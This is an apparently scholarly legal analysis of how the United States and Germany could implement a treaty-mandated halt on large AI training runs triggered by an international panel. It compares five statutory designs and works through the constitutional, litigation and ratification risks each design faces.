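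The horse racing case is a closer comparison. Under the original statute, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it lacked the power to question the corporation's view. The Fifth Circuit held this arrangement void in 2022 because the FTC was not really in charge. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the corporation's rules, and the Fifth Circuit has held twice that this cured the defect.

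The racing corporation made policy, whereas a panel applying a precise threshold would report a fact. Compulsory confirmation is therefore safer for the halt than it was for horseshoe rules, provided that the threshold leaves the panel little to judge. A drafter could also copy the fix to the racing law by requiring the secretary to issue the order within a day but allowing the secretary to amend or lift it later if new evidence showed that no system had met the threshold. The court accepted a similar sequence for racing, in which a rule might briefly apply before the agency changed it. It did so partly because the challengers had attacked the whole statute, which left room for a later case about a particular rule.

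Compulsory confirmation is less unusual in Germany. Statutes there often require an official to act once stated conditions are met, and a company can then ask an administrative court to decide whether they were. The court would have to examine the panel's evidence as well as the minister's order, because the minister would have made no finding of his own.

### How confirmation becomes a choice

Suppose Congress enacts the sample clause and a president signs it but objects that a real duty to confirm would let foreigners make American law. He announces that he will therefore read "shall" as "may". President George W. Bush read the diamond act this way. In his *Statement on Signing the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), he also claimed discretion over when to withdraw a certificate after the international body's decision had lapsed, and said that later changes to the diamond scheme could not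 bind a president unless Congress legislated again.

If Bush's reading applied to the halt, a president could ignore the panel's vote, or keep a halt going after the panel had lifted it. The clause would still look like compulsory confirmation, but in practice the panel would only be giving advice. An openly advisory design would be better, because the statute would then list what the president must consider, set a deadline and require him to explain a refusal. The sample clause does none of this because its drafters assumed he had nothing to decide.

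Whether a court would enforce the official's duty depends largely on the wording, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) shows. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits but cannot punish anyone who exceeds them. In 1971 Congress therefore told the secretary of commerce to certify to the president any country whose fishing "diminish[ed] the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. The president could then restrict imports of that country's fish.

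Secretaries certified countries five times over whaling quotas. The threat of sanctions produced promises to comply, but no president imposed any. Because of this, Congress made a penalty compulsory in 1979 but left the test for certification unchanged. Any country the secretary certified under the whaling convention would lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters.

The commission then set a zero quota for one stock of sperm whales and voted for a five-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan formally objected to both, which exempted it from them under the convention. In November 1984 Japan agreed with the American government to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the secretary would not certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, and two lower courts ruled that any catch above the quota required certification.

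The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote that the statute neither defined the crucial phrase nor listed what the secretary had to consider, and that Congress could easily have required certification of every deliberate catch above the limit. The Court let stand the secretary's judgment that a promise to stop whaling would save more whales than a penalty. He had not claimed that he could refuse certification for reasons unrelated to conservation, so the ruling did not free him from the statute altogether.

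A secretary of commerce facing a halt might reason the same way. If the clause required an order whenever AI "threatened human control", he could decide that a developer's promise of extra safeguards removed the threat. The sample clause gives him less room, because he can check a notice and count votes without judging the danger. It also names a cabinet secretary because the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the conservation groups sued, lets courts review federal agencies but does not cover the president.

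Even a well-worded duty needs someone who can enforce it. The whaling groups could sue because their members watched and studied whales and would be harmed if hunting continued. Everybody shares the worry about losing control of AI, and American courts do not usually accept such a shared worry as a personal injury. A developer that had stopped training while a competitor continued would have a better claim. The whaling litigation also took almost 20 months.

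Senator Bob Packwood, who had sponsored the compulsory penalty, proposed a different solution in 1984. After 1986, any country whose nationals hunted whales commercially without the commission's authorisation would be "deemed to be certified", whatever the secretary did. Congress did not adopt the proposal. A halt clause could likewise provide that the order takes effect after 24 hours even if the secretary has not signed. That would prevent an official from blocking the halt by doing nothing, but it would turn confirmation into a formality and bring back the constitutional objection that Bush raised. Congress cannot fully avoid both dangers, because softening the wording to reduce the risk of a constitutional challenge would let the official refuse.

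### D: the panel advises and an official decides

> Within five days of receiving a finding by the Panel, the Secretary shall decide, based on that finding and any other evidence, whether an AI system has met the threshold. If so, the Secretary shall order every developer above the compute limit to stop training within 72 hours. If not, the Secretary shall publish the reasons.

This design is the safest in American courts. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company could only advise the FCC. Because the official here makes his own finding, the design largely avoids objections about foreign power or improperly appointed officers. Congress would still have to write a definite threshold, because the Court struck down the oil ban in *Panama Refining* for lack of a standard, even though the decision belonged to the president.

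The design also suits Germany, where a minister could order the halt by regulation under Article 80(1). The panel would then exercise no public power, so the Lisbon judgment's concerns about transferring such power would hardly apply.

This design is slower, and its outcome is less certain. Assuming an official needs five days to read technical evidence and consult other agencies, that review alone would break a treaty promise to stop all training within 72 hours of the vote. To meet that deadline, Congress could give the official two days to decide and developers one day to stop, but a rushed decision is easier to challenge.

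The official may also refuse to trigger a halt. Companies that stand to lose money would press him not to, as would colleagues who fear that rival countries will cheat. Other governments would know this when deciding whether to stop their own developers. A duty to publish reasons makes a refusal more embarrassing and lets a court examine it, but may not produce a halt. This uncertainty is the main argument for accepting more legal risk with one of the automatic designs.

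### E: a ban from the start, with permission while the panel is silent

> No person may conduct a training run above the compute limit without a permit. The Agency shall issue a permit 30 days after a complete application unless the Panel has found that the threshold is met. Every permit ends 72 hours after the Panel makes such a finding.

In this design, the legislature forbids the activity itself, but the activity becomes lawful if the panel says nothing. MIRI's treaty draft is stricter for medium-sized training runs, because an inspector's silence would not be enough to permit them.

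Two American cases on city planning support this design. In 1912 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Richmond, Virginia, that let two thirds of the property owners on a street decide how far back new houses must stand. Five years later it upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the neighbouring owners consented. The justices distinguished the two because Chicago had imposed the ban itself and only allowed neighbours to lift it, while Richmond had let neighbours create the restriction.

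The support is limited, however. In 1928 the Court struck down a Seattle rule that in effect let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people, because no standard guided the neighbours and they could refuse for selfish reasons. A panel with a written threshold would be in a better position. But judges may notice that a developer with a permit is training lawfully until a foreign vote stops it, just as under the automatic statute. The standing ban would then help mainly by showing that Congress itself had decided the activity was dangerous.

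German law already uses this design, requiring a licence for many dangerous activities. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear licensing law that required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology. The judges accepted that open standard partly because a fixed one could soon become outdated and protect people less well. German authorities applied the standard under the supervision of German courts, so the decision would not justify letting a foreign panel apply an equally open one. A developer could also argue that banning every large run is disproportionate when most have caused no harm.

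The design adds no delay after a finding, but every new run would first have to wait an assumed 30 days, even if no danger existed. It also works badly if the panel is overworked or divided, because permits would continue to be issued. If a court struck out the panel's role, the result could be either a total ban with no permits or permits that nothing can end. The statute should specify which result Congress wants.

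### Thresholds and reasons

A precise threshold makes every design easier to defend. The whaling case also gives drafters a practical test. An official who wants to avoid acting should not be able to accept all the panel's evidence and still deny that the condition exists. Phrases such as "serious threat" or "loss of effective oversight" fail that test.

The panel should publish its reasons, and the German bond-purchase judgment is a model for this requirement. The United States has another reason to require them. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges review an American agency but not an international panel, and an agency that must confirm the panel's decision makes no finding of its own for judges to examine. The statute should therefore require the official to attach the panel's reasons to the order and defend them in court.

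### A fallback if a court strikes down the trigger

Congress expected a lawsuit over the deficit law at issue in *Bowsher*, so it included a replacement procedure in the law. If a court invalidated the comptroller general's role, the budget reports would go to a temporary joint committee, which would have five days to turn them into a joint resolution for Congress to vote on. Congress used the procedure after it lost the case. According to Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*, the resulting resolution put into effect the cuts that the Court had declared void.

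That fallback suited a budget, but a committee stage of five days would be too slow for a halt. A better one would replace an automatic trigger with the advisory design, so that the secretary could act on the evidence the panel had already sent:

> If a court holds section 3 invalid or suspends it, the Secretary shall decide within two days whether an AI system has met the threshold and, if so, shall order developers under section 4 to stop training.

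The words "or suspends" matter because the deficit law's fallback applied only if its procedures "are invalidated". A temporary court order might not count as invalidation, in which case developers could keep training until a final judgment.

The halt statute should include both a severability clause and a fallback. The severability clause tells judges to keep the rest of the statute if they strike down one part, which preserves the duty and the penalties. The fallback supplies a new way to activate that duty and those penalties.

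Germany could give a minister the same reserve power, with limits that satisfy Article 80(1). The last resort would be a new statute, which parliament can pass quickly, as it did for the bank rescue of October 2008. The government announced the rescue, worth up to €500 billion, on Monday 13 October. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 16/182* (2008) records the first reading on Wednesday. On Friday both chambers passed the bill and the federal president signed it. The law firm note by Zahn, Fietz and Willemsen, *Finanzmarktstabilisierungsgesetz*, confirms that the act was published the same day and took effect on Saturday 18 October.

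The whole process took five days, three of them from the first reading on. Even with a bill ready on the day of the vote, a halt law passed at that speed would use up the 72 hours before developers had any duty to stop. Conditions in 2008 were also unusually favorable. The two governing parties had a very large majority, the Bundesrat was unanimous, and everyone wanted a law before the markets opened on Monday. A motion by the opposition Free Democrats, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der FDP* (2008), described the Bundestag as ready to pass the bill despite objections to its content. Members might be less willing to overlook their objections to a law that closed part of an industry on the advice of a foreign panel.

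### Expiry and renewal

The model halt has no end date, which gives a developer an argument against it in both countries. The statute could end each halt after 90 days unless the panel finds, with fresh reasons, that the threshold is still met. This would keep the finding factual and give courts a recent record to examine. For a halt to continue past a longer limit, such as a year, the statute could require the legislature itself to review the costs and renew it.

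Renewal by the legislature has its own risk, because a halt could lapse while the danger continues, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty through inaction. In March 2020 several American surveillance powers expired although the House had passed a bill to renew them. The Senate later passed a different version, and Congress never agreed on a final text. The treaty should therefore state whether a country may let a halt lapse at home, and what the other parties may do if it does.

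### Cancelling a halt

Legislators will be more willing to approve an automatic halt if they know they can end it. In Germany, the legislature can repeal the duty by statute. If the halt took the form of a ministerial regulation, the statute authorizing it could also give the Bundestag a say by simple resolution, since the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 1958 that a regulation may depend on the Bundestag's consent where parliament has a legitimate interest in the subject.

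Under the U.S. Constitution, one house of Congress cannot change the legal rights of people outside Congress on its own. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and the attorney general suspended his deportation under a statute that let either house reverse the decision. In December 1975, the House reversed the suspensions for Chadha and five other people without a vote in the Senate or the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held this one-house veto unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed these people's legal rights, which required passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president.

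Congress had relied heavily on such vetoes, and Burger cited a count of 295 of them in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975. Justice White, dissenting, defended them as a useful political invention. Burger was willing to concede that they were useful, but he held that convenience did not make a procedure constitutional. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a ruling that had also struck down a veto by both houses together.

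A clause that let the House, the Senate or both of them end a halt by simple vote would therefore be void. In Chadha's case, Congress argued that if the veto was struck down, the attorney general's power to suspend deportations should be invalidated too. The Court disagreed, because the statute had a severability clause and could work without the veto. A court might likewise strike down the power to cancel a halt but leave the halt in force, even if members of Congress had accepted the halt only because they could cancel it.

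The lawful form is a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto:

> Congress may end a halt by joint resolution. Each house shall vote on such a resolution within five days of its introduction, and no senator may delay that vote by extended debate.

The fast timetable is valid because each house sets its own rules of procedure. But the need for the president's signature is a serious obstacle if he supports the halt. In March 2019 both houses voted to end President Donald Trump's emergency declaration on the border with Mexico, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

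An expiry date reverses this burden. If a halt lapses unless Congress renews it, either house can end it by refusing to vote for renewal, and the president cannot prevent this. Burger's opinion accepts a related device, a waiting period during which Congress can pass a law against a measure before it takes effect. Congress used one in 1973 to hold back new rules of evidence for federal courts. A halt has to take effect immediately, so the expiry date gives Congress its check after the halt has begun.

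Developers might also cite *Chadha* against the trigger itself, arguing that if the House cannot change a person's legal duties by its own vote, a foreign panel certainly cannot. Part of the government's answer is in Burger's opinion, which says that an official who acts within a statute is not legislating, because the statute limits what he can do, and that any objection to his power belongs under the nondelegation doctrine. The government would say the same of the panel. But Burger was describing the American executive, and no court has extended his reasoning to a body abroad.

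### The designs compared

For the United States, the most defensible design is probably compulsory confirmation with a later power to amend or lift the order, with the advisory design as a fallback. A government that cares more about the trigger surviving in court than about speed should start with the advisory design. Germany can use the automatic statute with less risk. The ratings below assume a precise threshold. A vague threshold would make every design except the advisory one much harder to defend.

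| Design | Legal risk in the United States | Legal risk in Germany | Delay before the 72 hours begin | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: panel orders companies directly | Very high | Moderate, if the treaty provides a tribunal | None | Officials or courts refuse to enforce the order |
| B: statute makes the finding binding | High, because no court has ruled on a foreign finder | Low to moderate | None, or up to 1 day for national publication | A court removes the panel's role and nothing can activate the duty |
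| C: official must confirm | Moderate to high; lower with a power to amend or lift the order | Low to moderate | 1 day | A president treats the duty as a choice |
| D: panel advises, official decides | Low | Low | Up to 5 days | The official refuses |
| E: ban from the start, permits until the panel objects | Moderate to high | Moderate, because the ban also covers harmless runs | None after a finding, but 30 days before each new run | The panel fails to act and permits continue |

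## When courts could stop or delay a halt

Every estimate of delay in the comparison of designs rests on the assumption that no court would step in. A developer that stands to lose money would certainly sue, and the effect would depend on when a court will hear the case. A suit before ratification can keep a country out of the treaty for months or years. A suit while the duty is dormant could settle whether the duty is valid before anyone needs it, and a suit after the panel's vote could let a company continue training during the emergency. German law allows citizens to sue very early, so most of the delay there would come before ratification. American courts usually wait until a law is about to harm someone, so the main lawsuit there would probably begin within hours of the vote.

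### Suing before Germany ratifies

After both chambers pass an act approving a treaty, the federal president has to sign it before Germany can ratify. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts complaints at this stage, although the act is not yet law. Its *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021) explains that ratification binds Germany towards other states, and that Germany may be unable to undo this alone. A judgment after ratification could therefore leave Germany with a treaty duty that it could perform only by violating its constitution.

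The German president normally agrees to wait before signing a challenged act. In March 2021, however, the judges ordered him not to sign the act approving the EU's recovery fund. They issued the order on the same day that the Bundesrat consented to the act. A Verfassungsblog post (2021) attributes the order to unclear communication with the president's office. The judges can therefore stop ratification within hours, before they have accepted any of the complainants' arguments.

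Three agreements show how long it can stay stopped. Germany voted twice on one of them, the Unified Patent Court.

| Agreement | Start of the delay | Court's decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro rescue fund | 29 June 2012, parliamentary approval | 12 September 2012 | 75 | Germany may ratify, on conditions |
| Unified Patent Court, first act | 31 March 2017, complaint | 13 February 2020 | 1,049 | Act void |
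| Unified Patent Court, second act | 18 December 2020, Bundesrat vote | 23 June 2021 | 187 | Applications rejected |
| EU recovery fund | 26 March 2021, Bundesrat vote | 15 April 2021 | 20 | Application rejected |

The rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), lends to euro countries in financial trouble. Its treaty could take effect only when countries providing 90 percent of the capital had ratified it, so the German case was delaying the fund for everyone. According to the ESM's history, the judges heard the case on 10 July 2012 and, because the matter was urgent, agreed to give a temporary ruling within about two months.

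In *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court let Germany ratify the European Stability Mechanism treaty if it first secured two points under international law. Germany's liability could not exceed about €190 billion without its representative's agreement, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep information from parliament. Germany also had to declare that it would not be bound by the treaty if these reservations proved ineffective. It ratified on 27 September 2012. In its final judgment, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against European Stability Mechanism and Fiscal Compact* (2014), the court rejected the remaining complaints on 18 March 2014, eighteen months after the temporary ruling.

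The judges could treat a halt treaty similarly and let Germany ratify it only if Germany first declares that the panel may not widen the threshold without the Bundestag's consent. Other governments would then have to accept the declaration or renegotiate, so putting the limit in the treaty would be better.

The Unified Patent Court is a shared court for patent disputes in the participating EU states. The Bundestag approved it unanimously in March 2017, with about 35 members present. Hilge and Klopschinski report in *The German Law Ratifying the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* that a private citizen filed a complaint three weeks later, arguing that the act of approval needed a two-thirds majority. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed almost three years later. Its *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020) held that moving cases from German courts to an international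 one changed the Basic Law in substance, so two thirds of all members had to vote for it.

Parliament passed the act again with the required majority, and the Bundesrat voted on 18 December 2020. The law firm Clifford Chance reports that two new applications reached the court the same day. The judges rejected both because the complainants had not properly explained how the agreement could violate their democratic rights, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for preliminary injunction* (2021). Although the complaints were inadmissible, they caused a delay of half a year.

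The two-thirds rule probably would not apply to a halt treaty. The judges imposed it because the patent agreement was closely tied to the EU and open only to EU members. A global treaty would rest on Article 24(1), which requires an ordinary majority. Three dissenting judges warned that the ruling would push parliament to seek two thirds whenever the required majority was in doubt. A German government with enough support should seek two thirds anyway and have the Bundestag's president record the majority.

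### How the German judges decide whether to wait

Judges can issue an interim order to stop something while they consider the full case. The fullest account of the test is in the Federal Constitutional Court's order of 15 April 2021 on the recovery fund. The judges normally ignore the arguments about constitutionality unless the complaint is inadmissible or clearly hopeless. They compare the mistake of blocking a measure that later turns out to be valid with the mistake of allowing one that later turns out to be void. They are reluctant to issue any interim order, more reluctant to suspend a law, and most reluctant where foreign relations are involved. Irreversible harm counts heavily.

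When complainants allege that a treaty violates the Basic Law's unamendable core, Germany's Constitutional Court also briefly examines the merits. If it is highly likely to find a violation, it stops ratification regardless of the consequences. In the 2012 case, it said that economic and political disadvantages could not outweigh such a violation. The court skips this examination when the complaint is only that an EU body has exceeded its powers, because a later judgment can still correct that.

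More than 2,200 people asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to stop the recovery fund, which let the EU borrow up to €750 billion after the pandemic. The judges thought a violation of the constitution's core was possible but not highly likely, so they compared the harm of wrongly blocking the fund with the harm of wrongly allowing it. Blocking it could cause a delay of two to three years if they had to consult the EU's Court of Justice, and the money would then come too late. They also accepted the government's assessment that a delay would damage relations with France. Allowing it could in theory cost Germany about €21 billion a year until 2058, but both chambers considered this unrealistic. The court did not block the fund, and the president signed the ratifying act on 23 April 2021. The court's *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision*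 (2022) reports that the judges upheld the act the following year by six votes to one.

If no AI system were close to the threshold, the government's argument that a halt treaty is urgent would be weaker, because a few months' delay would do little visible harm. The complainants would also have less to fear, since ratification alone would stop nobody's work. Much would depend on whether Germany could leave the treaty. If it could withdraw at short notice, ratification would be easier to reverse and the case for blocking it weaker, but Germany's promise would also be less reliable.

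Judging by this record, Germany's ratification would probably be delayed by three weeks to six months, or by several years if the court finds a real defect. Other countries could complete their own ratifications in that time, and the delay would let a training run escape a halt only if the threshold were crossed in the meantime.

### Why the duty may go untested while it is dormant

To challenge a statute in a United States federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court order could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court required threatened injuries to be "certainly impending". It also refused to count as an injury the money that the plaintiffs had spent guarding against a harm that might never occur.

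The dispute must also be ripe. Judges ask whether they can properly decide the question now and how much waiting would hurt the parties. *Texas v. United States* (1998) suggests that an early ruling on the halt would be hard to get. Texas had passed a law that let a state official appoint managers to run failing school districts, and it wanted a ruling that this did not need federal approval under voting rights law. The justices unanimously declined to decide because Texas could not name a district where it expected to use the power. A judge could similarly decline to hear a developer's challenge because the panel might never vote.

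The developer's best answer is *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983). California had banned new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court heard the utilities' challenge because they could not sensibly spend years and large sums planning a plant without knowing whether the ban was valid. AI companies also commit money to data centres years in advance. But California's ban was already in force, and the finding would have lifted it. The case therefore helps a developer challenge design E, which requires a permit from the first day. Under designs B, C and D, nothing is forbidden until the panel votes, so a court would probably find an earlier challenge premature.

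An American halt law could therefore be on the books for ten years without a court reviewing it, and the first ruling on its validity would come during the emergency. Other governments would have joined the treaty without knowing whether the United States could legally keep its promise.

Congress cannot create standing merely by authorising someone to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), a statute expressly allowed members of Congress to challenge it, but the Supreme Court dismissed their suit because they had no personal injury. Congress could, however, impose a small duty that applies now and exists only because of the trigger, such as keeping a tested plan for shutting down a training run within 72 hours. A company that had to pay for the plan would have an injury, and could argue that the duty to keep the plan is invalid if the trigger is.

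Congress could also choose the court and set a deadline for filing challenges. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit and allowed 165 days to file them. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban was due to start. TikTok could easily show an imminent injury because the law named the company and set a date. A dormant halt would not name developers or set a date, so the early duty would matter more than the filing deadline.

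Germany has less need of such devices because the court would probably have examined the treaty before ratification. A company could also complain directly about the implementing statute, but only within a year of the statute taking effect, and only if it could show that the statute already affected it. After that year, the company would have to wait for the vote.

### What an American judge could do after the vote

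The quickest remedy is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours, sometimes before hearing from the government. It normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same length. A preliminary injunction follows a fuller hearing and can last until the end of the case. The losing side can ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends the lower court's order during the appeal.

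To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours it and that an injunction serves the public interest. The Supreme Court stated this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over navy training with sonar that could injure whales. The justices lifted two restrictions on the training because they gave more weight to the navy's judgment about its training needs than to the likely harm to the whales and the people who studied them.

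The government would cite *Winter* repeatedly in a case about the halt, but judges in such cases defer to American commanders and officials, and under design B no American official would have judged the danger. The same is largely true under design C, where the secretary of commerce checks only the notice and the vote count. Design D gives the government more to rely on because the secretary makes his own finding. Under all three designs, the government's lawyers could add that Congress itself had decided to treat loss of control as a national emergency, if the statute said so.

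Until recently, a single judge could block a federal policy for the whole country. The Supreme Court restricted this on 27 June 2025 in *Trump v. CASA*, a birthright citizenship case, holding that an injunction should generally go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief. A judge who ruled for one developer could therefore leave the halt in force for the others. This gives the halt only limited protection, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and all of them can afford lawyers. If one won permission to continue, its competitors would have a strong reason to sue, and foreign governments would have a strong reason to doubt the treaty.

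*CASA* also did not decide what courts may do with agency orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows judges to postpone such orders and set them aside. Under designs C and D, a judge might therefore still suspend the secretary's order for every developer. Design B is safer on this point because the duty comes directly from the statute, so there is no order to suspend.

Developers would add other claims to the ones about delegation:

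- Under the Due Process Clause, they would say that they deserved a hearing before the shutdown. The Supreme Court allowed government inspectors to close dangerous surface mines first and hold the hearing afterwards in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), so a prompt hearing after the halt should be enough.
- Under the Takings Clause, they would demand compensation for idle computers. The Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The usual remedy is also money, which would not restart a training run.
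- Under the First Amendment, they would argue that training a model is a form of speech. A law that stops training because of its physical danger, whatever the model might say, should be easier to defend than one aimed at particular content.

### The tariff case

The litigation over President Trump's emergency tariffs shows how long a national economic measure can stay in force while courts consider whether it is legal. The dates below come mainly from the entry for *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

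| Date | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | Five importing businesses sue in the Court of International Trade | 0 |
| 22 April | The trade court refuses a temporary restraining order | 8 |
| 28 May | It rules the tariffs unlawful and permanently forbids them | 44 |
| 29 May | The Federal Circuit, the appeals court, suspends that ruling | 45 |
| 10 June | It extends the suspension for the whole appeal | 57 |
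| 29 August | It agrees that the tariffs are unlawful but delays the effect of its own ruling | 137 |
| 9 September | The Supreme Court takes the case | 148 |
| 5 November | The justices hear argument | 205 |
| 20 February 2026 | They rule against the tariffs | 312 |

A second trial court also ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Decisions Regarding Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2025). The government still collected them for 268 days after the trade court first held them unlawful. In August the Federal Circuit vacated the trade court's nationwide injunction because of *CASA*, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and told the lower court to reconsider the remedy. Squire Patton Boggs, another firm, noted that the appeals ruling would have no effect until the Supreme Court decided.

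Within days of the importers' win, the president used another statute to impose tariffs, and the trade court put several hundred related cases on hold, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Oregon v. Trump*.

This record favours a government defending a halt, with two reservations. First, a developer would have a better claim to irreparable harm than most importers had. The trade court refused the first request because the importers had not shown that they would suffer such harm before the next hearing. The government can refund tariffs, but nobody can restore the time a developer loses to its competitors, even if it saves its model and resumes the run later. Second, the courts granted the stays of May and June at the government's request, and the Federal Circuit stayed its August ruling on its own initiative to give the government time to go to the Supreme Court.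 A president who disliked the halt could decline to appeal, and the first injunction would then stand.

Courts have also blocked a national measure much faster. On 5 November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency published an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The Fifth Circuit suspended it the next day. Another appeals court revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again on 13 January 2022.

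The Fifth Circuit suspended the vaccine rule a month before its first deadline, which left workplaces as they were. The tariffs were already in force, and the stays kept them in force. Judges who are unsure often prefer to change as little as possible. This habit favours the developer during the 72 hours after a panel vote, when companies are still training, and favours the halt once training has stopped. The hours before the deadline are therefore when the government faces the greatest risk of a court blocking the halt.

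### The first days under designs B, C and D

Like the comparison of designs, the calendar below assumes that every government hears of the vote at once and that the agency is ready to act. It also assumes that the panel publishes its finding at noon on a Monday, that officials use all the time the sample clauses allow, and that each deadline falls at noon. Finally, it assumes that developers have prepared their lawsuits in advance, file them in the United States within a day of coming under the duty, and get a decision on a temporary restraining order a day later.

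| Day | B: finding binds directly | C: secretary must confirm | D: secretary decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | Finding published; the 72 hours begin | Secretary receives the finding | Secretary receives the finding |
| 1, Tuesday | Developers sue | Secretary issues the order; the 72 hours begin | Review |
| 2, Wednesday | Judge decides | Developers sue | Review |
| 3, Thursday | Training must stop | Judge decides | Review |
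| 4, Friday | | Training must stop | Review |
| 5, Saturday | | | Secretary issues the order or refuses; the 72 hours begin |
| 6, Sunday | | | Developers sue |
| 7, Monday | | | Judge decides |
| 8, Tuesday | | | Training must stop |

If the judge refuses to intervene, training stops on the day shown. If he instead rules for the developer under design B on Wednesday, the government could ask an appeals court for a stay that evening. If that court granted one within a day, as the Federal Circuit did in the tariff case, the halt would take effect on Thursday as planned, or a few hours late. But appeals courts do not normally review temporary restraining orders, and if this one declined, the developer could train for another two to four weeks. Under C, the same would happen a day later. Under D, the government would have five extra days to prepare its defence, but a suit filed before the secretary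 decided would probably be premature, so the case would still have to be heard in the last 72 hours.

Most judges would probably hesitate to release a developer from a halt after an international panel had warned that AI was escaping control, particularly if the government supported the halt. A halt under Design B is most at risk of being blocked or delayed, because the design raises a new and serious constitutional question and each developer might bring its case before a different judge. Under Design D, a court would more likely look for errors in the secretary's reasoning, which the secretary could correct in a new order.

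Afterwards the case would slow down. At the pace of the tariff litigation, a trial court would issue its full ruling in the seventh week and the Supreme Court in the eleventh month. A halt that expired every 90 days would have needed three renewals by then. The Supreme Court can move faster, as it did in 1952 when it ruled on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after the seizure began, though Truman kept control of the mills until the ruling.

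In Germany, a developer could ask an administrative court to suspend a minister's order under C or D. Under B it would have to ask for a provisional ruling that it need not stop, or go straight to the Federal Constitutional Court, which can act on the same day, as it did in March 2021. Only the Constitutional Court may strike down the statute. Its strict test for interim orders would favour the halt, because the measure would carry out a treaty and a loss of control might be irreversible. If an earlier ruling had let Germany ratify the treaty, the developer would also have fewer constitutional arguments and would probably focus on whether the panel's evidence met the definition.

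Congress could further reduce the American risk by forbidding judges to suspend the halt before a final judgment. During the Second World War, it sent challenges to price controls to one special court and barred temporary orders against the controls. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A developer would reply that an American official set the wartime prices, whereas an international body would trigger the halt. Judges would accept a ban on temporary orders more readily if the special court had to rule within weeks. The German legislature could hardly adopt such a ban, because Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees access to a court, which for a company with a 72-hour deadline will often mean a right to an interim order.
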